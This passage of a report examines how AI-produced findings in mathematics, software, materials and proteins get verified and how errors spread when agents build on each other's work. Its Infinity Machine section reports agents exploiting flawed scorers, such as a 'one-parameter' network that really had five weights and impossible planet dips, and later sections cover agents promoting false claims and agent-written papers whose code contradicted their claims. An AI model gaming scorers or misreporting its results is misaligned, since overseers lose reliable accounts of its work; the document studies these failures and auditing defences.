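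One of the manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis confirms the manuscript's conclusion, but not its argument. An agent that used a lemma from the manuscript could still be building on an error.

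### Where the Navier–Stokes claim stands

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, OpenAI presented a proof that such a flow can break down, along with a version in Lean. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI's system found the proof in about 88 hours and took another 17 to formalise and verify it.

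Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but expected further scrutiny. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem appeared to be settled and that the institute's evaluation was deliberately unhurried. The institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

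The theorem is narrower than many headlines suggested. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that OpenAI's construction uses an outside force, such as stirring, which the institute's official wording allows. The theorem leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. An agent that applied it to an unforced fluid would be wrong, even though the proof it cited was correct.

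On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that an unforced fluid can break down too. They did not release a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so in late November nobody outside the team could fully check the claim.

| Claim | What formal checking has settled | What still needs human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The proof is valid, and the certifying groups confirm that the statement is the right one | An explanation of why it is true |
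| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI's formal proof passes Lean's check | The institute's review and general acceptance |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Nothing conclusive while the data file is missing | The whole argument |
| Main results of the 722 with a Lean proof (about 42%) | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement matches the problem, and whether the result matters |
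| The other main results (about 58%) | Nothing | All of that, and the proof itself |

Lean cannot settle questions of credit either. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Alpöge's unpublished work, which the company denies. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the August results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at among the 722 cited other work better. Some of the 722 are also hard to read, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. An agent can build on an unreadable theorem in Lean without risk to its own proof, but people will struggle to adapt an idea they can't follow.

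### Agents that improve one another's solutions

In software and optimisation, the usual check is a scoring program like those on EinsteinArena. The *Infinity Machine*, whose author tested it on fourteen problems in October 2026, keeps an archive of scored solutions. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 receives an earlier solution and has about an hour to improve it. A scoring program that the agent can't change then runs the new solution and adds it to the archive.

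Building on earlier results worked well when the check was exact. One task was to adapt 26 quantum circuits to a particular chip with as few extra operations as possible. A standard method, SABRE, needs 68,559 extra operations. The agents reduced this to 24,228 in their first session, 12,261 in the second and 12,087 in the third. A program replayed every circuit to confirm it performed all the original operations in a valid order, so each session could start from the previous session's best result without reviewing how the agents had reached it.

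A design can pass every test and still fail for a later user. On another task, the agents cut a simulated chip component's energy use per calculation by 77.7%, with identical outputs. But the final design works only if the surrounding hardware loads the data in exactly the pattern used in the tests. The agent recorded this in its notebook, but an agent that reuses the design without reading the notebook might find out only when the chip gives wrong answers.

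Several agents reported faults in the operator's own setup. Two found that their checking tool still contained placeholders and crashed. Another noticed that two of the 26 circuit files were identical. On a different problem, an agent found that one of the operator's numerical steps gave invalid results at a point in the record solution. The agents exposed these errors while doing something else, though the crash was impossible to miss.

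Flaws in the scoring were different, because they raised the agents' scores. *Infinity Machine* describes four incidents in which agents exploited them:

| Task | Flaw in the scorer | What the agents submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest neural network that adds two 10-digit numbers | It missed weights written as constants in the code | A "one-parameter" network that really had five |
| Find a larger quantum code on seven qubits | It gave partial credit to codes that were far from valid | An unconfirmed code that outscored the best confirmed one |
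| Find planets that dim their stars, first version | It set no physical limits | Dips of 500–1,200% in a star's light, when 100% is total darkness |
| Find planets, second version | It did not limit claims based on one or two dips | 240 claims based on a single dip and 39 based on two |

In two of the four incidents, the agents' reports described the exploit before the operator found it in the scores. Reading the notebooks was therefore an easy way to catch some exploits. Of 104 recorded runs in the fourteen campaigns, 39 beat their parent's score, and eight of those owed some or all of the gain to a flaw in the scorer that the operator later fixed.

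### How later solutions inherit a flaw

A search that builds on its best solutions treats an exploit as progress. The Infinity Machine picks each parent with a probability proportional to

σ(10(s − s̄)) / (1 + c),

where s is the solution's score, s̄ is the average of the three highest scores, c is the number of times agents have already built on it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the archive holds two honest solutions that score 0.6 and an exploit that scores 1.0, none of which has served as a parent yet. The system picks the exploit 69% of the time. If the next solution keeps the exploit and also scores 1.0, the chance that the following parent contains it rises to 90%.

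An agent that builds on a solution that exploits a flaw in the scorer has little reason to remove the exploit, since a version without it would score lower. The flawed scorer skews the search even if every agent knows about the flaw, whereas a false premise spreads only if an agent relies on it.

The system has a mode in which agents also choose the problem and write the scorer. In one such run, the task was to find a network that sorts 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. The agent that wrote the scorer entered the range the wrong way round, so a network with 186 comparisons got the top score of 1.0, the record got 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have got 0.364. All the checks missed this. One confirmed that the scorer counted comparisons correctly, and an auditing agent read the range as its author had intended. No agent beat the record, so the mistake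 did no harm. If one had, the system would have left the discovery in the archive and reported a worse network.

In another run, an audit did catch a different mistake. The first agent took 215 as the record for a problem about error-correcting codes. The auditing agent looked at a public leaderboard, downloaded a solution of size 223 and confirmed it with its own program. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a known solution and reported it as new. The auditor had instructions to look for faults and access to information the first agent had missed.

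The operator also tested the scorers on cases with known answers. The final version of the planet scorer accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one catalogue and none of 80 invented ones. Running it on more of the agents' claims would not have measured its accuracy, because nobody knew which of those claims were true.

### What reuse adds to the check

Mathematics and software offer unusually good conditions for reuse to expose errors, but they only partly support the view that it does. Using a misstated theorem inside Lean can reveal the mistake, and agents found some faults in the Infinity Machine's setup by working with it. But the checker rejects most invalid proofs and broken circuits before anyone can build on them. This better supports the view that whether errors are exposed or compounded depends on an outside check. In one case where the proof was not in Lean, a sign error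 ended up in three manuscripts.

The machine's check mainly leaves out the choice of statement, definitions and scoring rule, and the interpretation of the result. This part is sometimes only a few lines above a proof of millions of lines, so people can realistically read it with care. Every later result also shares it. A second reader may not be enough, though. The operator of the Infinity Machine entered the scoring range the wrong way round on the chip task, and the agent later made the same mistake on the sorting problem.

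## Materials and proteins, where the check is a measurement

Testing a predicted crystal requires making it, which can take days or months, and determining a protein's structure can take years. Models make these predictions in seconds, so other models and laboratories start to use them long before anyone has measured more than a small share. An error therefore has much more time to spread than it does in mathematics or software, where, for example, a scoring program can test a sorting network in seconds.

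GNoME, an AI system that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, predicted about 2.2 million crystal structures, and its developers listed 384,870 of them as stable. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 309 years to try every structure on the list. A hundred such laboratories would need about three years, if their furnaces could make all of the compounds. A 2026 review, *From prediction to realization*, estimates that AI has predicted millions of stable structures and that laboratories have made only several hundred of them.

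### What GNoME's calculations leave out

A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. GNoME's neural networks estimate the energies of candidate crystals, and a physics calculation called density functional theory then tests the promising ones. The results become training data for the next round, so GNoME learns partly from its own candidates, but with an outside check on their energies.

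That check is incomplete because the standard calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in a definite place. In many real crystals, similar elements share the same positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. If potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt, for example, the potassium atoms turn up anywhere that sodium could be. This disorder is hard to calculate, so the usual method gives each element its own positions, and the resulting ordered crystal can look like a new material.

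Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reports that GNoME was trained on crystals with at most four elements but also predicted crystals with five or six. A discovery tool should go beyond its training data in this way, but more elements also give it more chances to separate atoms that would mix in a real crystal.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked for this problem in GNoME's results. The two chemists read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in its public showcase and found many improbable orderings of atoms. One entry puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. If the two elements mix across those sites, the compound has the same structure as a known one that contains lanthanum.

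They also drew ten structures at random from the full list of 384,870 and found a known crystal with a matching structure for every one. Ten is a small sample, but if it was truly random, at least 74% of the list probably has such a match (the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval). The elements can differ, so a match doesn't mean someone has already made the compound. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME could find new compositions for one complicated type of alloy.

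A count of symmetry types across the whole list supports the same conclusion, because separating atoms that would normally mix makes a crystal less symmetrical. The two most common symmetry types among measured crystals each account for about 8% of them, but for only 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's list. About a third of the list belongs to four types that are rare among measured crystals. Anyone could have run this comparison without making any samples. Another 11% or so of the list contains highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, so those compounds are unlikely to be useful even if the predictions are right.

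DeepMind rejected the criticism and replied that even small changes in a material's composition can lead to important technology, according to enikos.gr's summary of a BBC report. This is a fair point about usefulness, since modern electronics is based on silicon with a tiny amount of another element added. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about disorder, because a compound whose atoms mix at random is not the one GNoME predicted.

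### A laboratory that read its own results

The A-Lab seemed to supply the missing measurements. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. The experiment did not directly test GNoME's list, because the targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials, and the researchers used DeepMind's data only to cross-check their stability. But the Materials Project relies on the same kind of calculation as GNoME and has the same difficulty with disorder.

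The laboratory handled each target in five steps:

1. The researchers selected compounds that the database marked as theoretical and that should be stable in air.
2. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature.
3. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product.
4. An instrument fired X-rays at the powder and recorded the angles at which they scattered strongly. These peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged.
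5. Software decided which compounds the powder contained. If the target made up less than half of it, another program proposed a new recipe.

In the last step, a neural network first identified the compounds in the sample. It had been trained on simulated X-ray patterns, mostly based on measured crystals. No measured pattern was available for the target, so the researchers simulated one from its computed structure. A second program then adjusted the details of the identified structures until their calculated pattern matched the sample's measured pattern as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. This program had been trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound. It was rewarded for improving the fit in few steps, but not for trying a rival structure.

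An instrument recorded the X-ray pattern, but the claim that the laboratory had made the target came from software that used the target's predicted structure.

### The same omission twice

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious concerns soon after the A-Lab paper came out (Chemistry World, 2024). Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him, and their groups checked the results compound by compound. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They counted 36 compounds as full successes by the laboratory's own standard, including two that needed human help, and found at least one problem with 35 of them.

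| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was identified correctly but others had already reported it | 3 |

The third problem is the most important here. The calculation treated the atoms as ordered, and the analysis software compared the X-ray patterns with that ordered structure. Neither step allowed for disorder, so the experiment could not easily correct the prediction. The software took its assumption from the calculation, whereas language models share blind spots because their training is similar.

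In some cases the error was visible in the laboratory's own data. One target was Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide in which magnesium and nickel were supposed to occupy separate positions. That arrangement would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The researchers fitted the pattern with a disordered structure and counted the synthesis as a success. But chemists have studied disordered mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide for many years.

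The spacing of the atoms also pointed to such a mixture. The repeating unit of the crystal measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and in a mixture it changes roughly in proportion to the amount of nickel. The A-Lab's value was 4.203, which corresponds to

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

or about 26% nickel. The recipe contained 25%.

A rough calculation shows why disorder was likely from the start. If a fraction x of the shared positions holds one element and the rest hold another, random mixing lowers the free energy per position by up to

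−kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant. With x = 1/4 at 1,000 °C, the temperature at which the A-Lab heated this mixture, the gain is about 62 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per metal atom. Half of the atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are metals, so this is 31 meV per atom. The revised supplement to the A-Lab paper gives a driving force of only 11 meV per atom towards the ordered compound. Mixing doesn't always win, since a random arrangement can cost some energy too. But the calculation left out a term almost three times as large as the one it relied on.

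For other targets, the measurement could hardly have revealed the error. Five were compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In one, the third metal is tin. A tin atom has 50 electrons and an antimony atom 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered crystals produce almost identical patterns. A good fit to the ordered structure was therefore almost no evidence that the atoms were ordered.

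Leeman and colleagues had to take the X-ray data from the published graphs, which lowered its quality, and they don't claim that their own fits are final. Their argument mostly doesn't depend on final fits, because someone who claims a new material has to show that known materials explain the evidence less well, and the A-Lab's analysis hadn't done this.

The A-Lab did expose some errors in the calculations. When it tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, every attempt produced LaMnO₃ instead, which the calculations had shown to be highly unstable. Chemists have made LaMnO₃ many times, so the calculated energy was probably wrong. The software could identify this unexpected product because its diffraction pattern was already known. It could not pick out the disordered compounds in the same way because they looked too much like the targets.

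### What the A-Lab's researchers corrected

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also provided new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. That evidence is useful but doesn't settle the dispute, because an ordered compound and its disordered version contain the same elements in the same proportions.

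In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, accepting that readers could misinterpret their claim of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The researchers also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 successes by hand, and outside reviewers assessed this work. The reanalysis confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 compounds and was inconclusive for the other four.

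The two sides disagree less than "no new materials" and "36 of 40 correct" suggest, because they define success differently. A disordered version of a compound may count as a success if the laboratory only had to produce the intended composition, but it is a failure if the goal was the ordered crystal from the database. An agent that reads only the success rate can't tell which definition was used.

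The claim of novelty changed most. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, originally stated that 52 of its 58 targets had no known earlier synthesis. Its revised supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for 44 of the 57 remaining targets. The other 13 have no earlier report listed, and the laboratory failed to make nine of them.

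The researchers had originally screened for novelty with an automated search of a handbook and a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. Such a search can easily miss a disordered compound. A 1992 paper, for example, describes a series of mixtures as NiₚMg₁₋ₚO. Mg₃NiO₄ belongs to this series (p = 1/4), but its formula looks different.

This history gives little support to the view that reuse exposes errors. The A-Lab used predictions in a way that should have tested them, and it found some wrong energies but missed the disorder. Palgrave and his colleagues found the disorder by deliberately checking the published work. They could not have reanalysed the A-Lab's conclusions without the measured patterns, which shows the value of publishing them.

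### Proteins: one error reduced and one bias passed on

Structural biologists have gone further in reusing predictions. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins within a year, according to enikos.gr. Researchers took half a century to collect the roughly 250,000 measured structures in the public archive. Developers who want more training data than the archive holds have to use predictions.

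Training on an older model's predictions helped to correct an error in AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. Many proteins contain stretches with no fixed shape. These stretches are usually missing from measured structures, so a model trained only on measurements gets few examples of them. Early versions of AlphaFold 3 tended to fold them into compact shapes that looked plausible but were invented. Its developers therefore added structures predicted by an older version of AlphaFold to the training data. The older version usually drew shapeless stretches as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same, which made the invented shapes much less common.

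This worked because the two models failed in different ways and the developers knew which error they wanted to remove. The older model's loops aren't real shapes either, but a biologist can recognise them as a sign that no fixed shape exists. If the older model had also invented compact shapes, training on its output would have reinforced that error.

Predictions have had a more mixed effect on models that design proteins. Given the shape of a protein's backbone, these models propose a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. In 2022 Chloe Hsu and colleagues trained one on measured structures and 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. On backbones unlike those in its training data, it chose the natural amino acid at 51% of positions, almost 10 percentage points more than earlier methods, so the predicted structures clearly helped it learn about real proteins.

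They can also pass on a bias. In 2025 Cheng Tan and colleagues reported that AlphaFold's structures are systematically cleaner and more regular than measured ones. A design model that depends on fine details of the backbone can learn this regularity and then perform worse on real structures, which are more varied. This is compatible with the 10-point advantage, because training on millions of slightly idealised structures can produce a better model than training on a few thousand accurate ones, even if the model also learns the bias.

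The bias is harder to notice if the designer also uses AlphaFold to check designs. Designers often have it predict how a proposed sequence will fold, and keep the sequence if the prediction matches the intended shape. This is a sensible way to discard bad designs, because making every protein would be slow and expensive. But a match may partly reflect regularities that the design model learned from AlphaFold, so somebody has to make the protein and measure it to find out whether it folds as intended.

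AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, which is partly why biologists value it, as Google DeepMind points out. A developer can leave the low-scoring parts out of the training data. But this doesn't remove errors in the parts that score highly, and a small bias that runs through all of AlphaFold's predictions may be such an error.

### What makes a measurement independent

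An X-ray instrument works the same way whatever an AI system predicts, but the A-Lab shows that this isn't enough to make a measurement an independent check. Its independence depends on who chose the measurement, who read the result, and whether a negative result would have been recognisable.

The last of these can be put in numbers. Suppose a target has a one in three chance of being ordered before anyone measures it, so the odds are 1 to 2. After the software reports a match,

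new odds = old odds × (chance of a match if ordered) / (chance of a match if disordered).

If the software reports a match for 95% of ordered samples and 90% of disordered ones, a match raises the chance that the atoms are ordered only from 33% to 35%. Matches in ten separate samples would raise it to 46%, even if the software's mistakes were independent, which is doubtful. Now suppose someone looks for the extra peak instead, and finds it in 95% of ordered samples and 5% of disordered ones. Finding it once raises the chance from 33% to about 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show why one test that disordered samples usually fail is stronger evidence than many tests that almost every sample passes.

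Two tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses meet these conditions better. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance, and had not yet published the answer. In 2024 he gave the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the first matched the team's own finding that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses, which let them move between host species. Google confirmed that the system had no access to the team's findings. The experiments were already finished, so the AI system could not have influenced which tests were chosen or how the results were interpreted.

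The other is the liver-scarring test, in which Gary Peltz of Stanford tested two drugs of his own choice alongside Co-Scientist's three. Neither of his showed any benefit, so the assay does not give a favourable result for every drug.

| Case | Who chose the test | Who read the result | Could a negative result have been recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, magnesium–nickel oxide | The laboratory's builders | Software and the builders | Yes, from a missing peak |
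| A-Lab, tin–antimony compound | The laboratory's builders | Mainly software | Hardly, because the patterns are almost identical |
| Co-Scientist, superbugs | Penadés's team, before the AI system answered | The same team | Yes, if the explanations had not matched |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | Peltz | People in the laboratory | Yes, and two other drugs failed |

Google DeepMind chose both Co-Scientist cases to illustrate its system's abilities, so they are weak evidence of how often its hypotheses are right. There is also no sign that other AI systems had built on either hypothesis before people tested it. A more revealing case would be a false hypothesis that several agents had used before an independent laboratory tested it, but no clear example has emerged.

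A laboratory can make its measurements more independent and stay automated. Leeman and colleagues recommend first trying to explain each result with known materials, including unreacted ingredients and every known compound that the elements could form. Software could do much of this if its library included disordered crystals, in which atoms share positions. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that an expert will have to check the results until AI systems can handle this disorder.

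A second instrument can also help, provided it measures something different. Dartsi (2025) describes work at Berkeley to have the A-Lab analyse samples automatically under an electron microscope, which can identify the elements at each spot. This should reveal when a powder is a mixture of several known compounds, but not whether the atoms within one compound are ordered, because the composition is the same either way.

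## Whether a discovered error reaches the work built on it

Robert Palgrave raised concerns about the A-Lab soon after its paper came out in 2023, but the formal correction did not appear until 2026. In the meantime, an agent that read only the original paper could have concluded that all 41 reported successes were new materials, although other chemists already knew that some were not.

Finding an error is only the first step in correcting it. The agent that finds it may work around it and tell nobody. If the agent does report it, somebody still has to find the work that used the false result, recheck that work, and then do the same for whatever depends on it.

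### Errors that stay in the ordinary literature

A fabricated reference is one of the easiest errors to confirm, because the cited paper does not exist. In a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues reported an audit of 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers. The letter, quoted at length in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In a test on 500 entries, 91% of the audit's flags were correct, so a few hundred of the 4,046 are probably false alarms. The audit did not measure how many fabricated references it missed.

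Publishers had corrected almost none of these papers. Particle News' *audit finds steep rise in fake citations across biomedical papers* reports that publishers had taken no action on about 98% of them, while CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that Topaz said none of the mistakes had led to a correction or retraction. But many of the papers were recent, and most publishers may not have known about the references before the audit. The figures show that easily confirmed errors can stay in print, but they are weaker evidence of how publishers respond once somebody tells them.

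### Tracing a withdrawn claim

A dependency record is the part of a finding's provenance that lists the earlier results it uses and what it uses them for. A useful entry would contain four things:

1. The exact item used, such as a number, dataset, program or lemma, and its version.
2. The part of the new finding that needs it.
3. Whether the conclusion would survive without it.
4. The test to rerun if the item changes.

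An ordinary reference list is a poor substitute, because it doesn't distinguish a paper's essential premises from its background reading.

The invented chain about mathematics exercises shows how such a record would work. Finding 1's gain of 6 points came from test questions hidden among the exercises. Finding 2 reported a gain of 9 points for a larger model, finding 3 fitted a rule to both gains, and finding 4 based a training plan on that rule. Suppose finding 5 uses the exercises only to measure training time, and finding 6 recommends more mathematics in training, based on finding 4 and on a separate experiment with different exercises and fresh questions. An agent then discovers the hidden test questions and withdraws finding 1's claimed gain.

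| Finding | What it takes from earlier work | What the recheck does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The exercises and the test from finding 1 | Tests the larger model on fresh questions; the gain disappears |
| 3 | The gains in findings 1 and 2 | Finds no gains left to fit, so the rule goes |
| 4 | The rule in finding 3 | Repeats the search without the rule and replaces the plan |
| 5 | The exercises from finding 1, for timing only | Nothing, because the timings are still right |
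| 6 | The plan in finding 4 and a separate experiment | Removes the plan and keeps what the experiment supports |

A search for work that relies on the claimed 6-point gain would turn up findings 3, 4 and 6 but miss finding 2, which is based on its own measurement. Whoever withdraws the claim therefore has to identify the faulty exercises too. The rechecks also have to be done in order, because nobody can refit the rule until they know how much of finding 2 is still valid. Rechecking can stop on any branch where a result is unchanged.

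Lean provides much of this record automatically, because a proof has to name the theorems it uses. If someone removes a lemma, every proof that needs it stops working. In most other research, the record depends on what the agents choose to declare.

### False beliefs in a shared memory

Agents that work together often have a shared memory, a store of claims that all of them can read and add to. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a false claim gets into such a memory. Six agents worked for six rounds on an invented scenario, so they could not recall the answer from training. In each round, the agents read their own sources and the store, then proposed claims with supporting evidence. An admission rule decided which claims entered the store. A consumer, which was another copy of the model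 that ran the agents, then answered a question using only the store.

The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: three small open ones and Claude Opus 5. When the store held one false claim about the question and no true one, the consumer repeated the false claim in 97–99% of cases, depending on the model. The consumer declined to answer in all 1,551 cases where the rule had admitted nothing, so it wasn't guessing. Believing the store is fairly reasonable when there is no other source. But an agent that notices an error and silently works around it leaves the next user with a store that holds only the false claim.

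A competing true claim helped a lot. With one true and one false claim in the store, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases, and both answers in another 29%. With three or more false claims and one true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, but this setup had just 24 cases. An authoritative source had confirmed the truth in every scenario with competing claims, so a correction from an ordinary agent might help less.

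If one agent posts a claim and another rewords it, a rule that counts supporters will count the rewording as fresh support, although both versions go back to the same source. Li and colleagues tested this by giving an agent a false source and a reworded copy of it. The table compares five of the eight rules. Each range runs from the lowest model's result to the highest, and the figures for copies are averages across the models.

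| Rule for admitting a claim | False answers, all scenarios | Right answers, where the scenario had one | False answers after a reworded copy | The same, if the copy has an authoritative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote of the cited sources | 34–45% | 62–77% | 85% | 78% |
| An AI judge decides | 19–45% | 40–78% | 67% | 73% |
| Require two sources, not counting near-identical copies | 11–18% | 17% | 68% | 75% |
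| Require an authoritative type of source and no contradiction | 6–9% | 58–65% | 0% | 70% |

Voting did little better than admitting everything, partly because a claim with a single supporting source won if nothing contradicted it. Requiring two sources kept out many false claims but even more true ones. Only the rule based on the type of source kept false answers rare and still let the consumer answer most questions correctly. But it relied on a label and failed when the label was wrong. In a research archive, "laboratory measurement" would be a natural label to trust, and the A-Lab's claims would have had it even though software had interpreted the X-ray patterns.

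Li and colleagues also tested a rule given perfect information about which sources were copies. It rejected every copy but accepted 95% of the false claims that a second source had stated independently. Tracing claims to their origin can filter out copies, but it doesn't help when two separate sources make the same mistake.

None of the rules removed claims after admitting them, so all 1,695 false beliefs admitted during the experiments stayed in the store. The store had functions for contesting and replacing beliefs, so this result reflects a limit of the rules and doesn't show that agents tried to correct the store and failed.

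The agents' declarations would also have been a poor record of dependencies. They had instructions to name any stored belief that a new claim relied on, but in the 60 main scenarios the agents running on Qwen3.5-9B named none for their 78 claims. The Claude agents declared a dependency for roughly 38% of theirs. When the researchers cut off the Claude agents' access to the store, the number of claims fell by about three quarters, which suggests that many claims with no declared dependency had also relied on it. The number of false beliefs entering the store fell only from 28 to 27, so in this test reading the store added a lot of agreement but almost no new falsehoods.

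### Claims that outlast their source

An archive may also contain made-up claims. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how these spread in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They wrote 540 false claims, each stating that an invented thing belonged to a category. One agent promoted a claim, and five honest agents judged it in each of ten rounds. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. When an honest agent accepted the claim, it published a supporting article that the others could find.

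When the researchers simply asked the ten models about the false claims, the models accepted at most 9% of them. After ten rounds with the other agents, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. It averaged 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models were not always more resistant. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 85% of the claims, and the 32-billion one accepted 94.5%. The Qwen models accepted 72% of the claims about mathematics and 98% of those about commerce.

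The experiment made deception easy. The original web pages didn't mention the invented things, so nothing contradicted the claims, and the agents could not run a test. An agent also had orders to promote the claims, while honest research errors usually have no such promoter. But when the researchers removed the promoter after five rounds in tests with two small models, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds at every level of plausibility. The old articles were still online, and the agents still had their memories.

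Yu and colleagues then tried four defences, apparently with the smallest Qwen model.

| Defence | Honest agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Label the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Remind agents to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Publish articles refuting the claim, after the promoter has left | 57.1% |
| Send a correction to every agent, after the promoter has left | 27.8% |

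A specific correction worked much better than general caution, and delivering it to every agent worked better than leaving it where agents might find it. A refutation in an archive is like the refuting articles, which more than half of the agents either didn't find or didn't believe. A dependency record identifies who needs a correction, so the correction could be delivered to them directly.

Even a correction that reaches most users may not stop an error from multiplying. Suppose 20 more users build on a false finding after somebody records the error, and half of those who ignore the correction each produce a new false result. If a third of the users ignore it, the finding leads to 20 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 3.3, further false results. That number falls below one only if fewer than a tenth of the users ignore the correction.

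### Checking papers against their own records

A dependency record also has to connect each claim in a paper to the code and data behind it. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, an auditing system that does this for papers written by agents. For each claim, ReAgent lists the method, dataset, settings, metric and reported result, and finds the matching code. It then looks for discrepancies, such as a missing method or a result typed directly into the program, and reruns the experiment where possible.

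Shen and colleagues started with 188 projects from one automated research system. They left out 92, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. They inspected the other 96 themselves and found 28 whose code did not match the claims. The most common faults were a method that differed substantially from its description and test data that had leaked into training.

The table shows how well three methods, all running on GPT-5.4, found those faults by reading the code. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

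| Method | Faulty projects found, out of 28 | Sound projects wrongly flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit, adapted from earlier work | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

ReAgent was clearly the best of the three, but 16 of its 39 flags were wrong. The flags were judged against an inspection that began with faults suggested by Claude models. People checked those suggestions and looked again at the projects where the models had suggested none, but the inspection may still have missed faults that both people and models tend to overlook.

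Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers of 33 projects, but eight of them had code that didn't match their claims. ReAgent caught seven of these by reading the code. One project, for example, reported an improvement from a method that its code did not use.

A fuller record makes research easier to audit. *DiscoveryAgent* presents a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. Its developers took 50 claims from each of three research systems and falsified 25 of each 50, usually by making results look better. With DiscoveryAgent's full record, an auditing agent scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that combines the share of false claims found with the share of flags that are right. With only the final report, it scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so without the record it must have flagged very few.

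A score of 0.965 corresponds to about two mistakes in 50 claims. If both were false alarms, the auditor would have wrongly flagged 8% of the 25 sound claims. Because the planted errors contradicted the record, the test measures how well an auditor can compare a claim with its evidence, but not whether the auditor would notice a bad experiment that the paper reports accurately.

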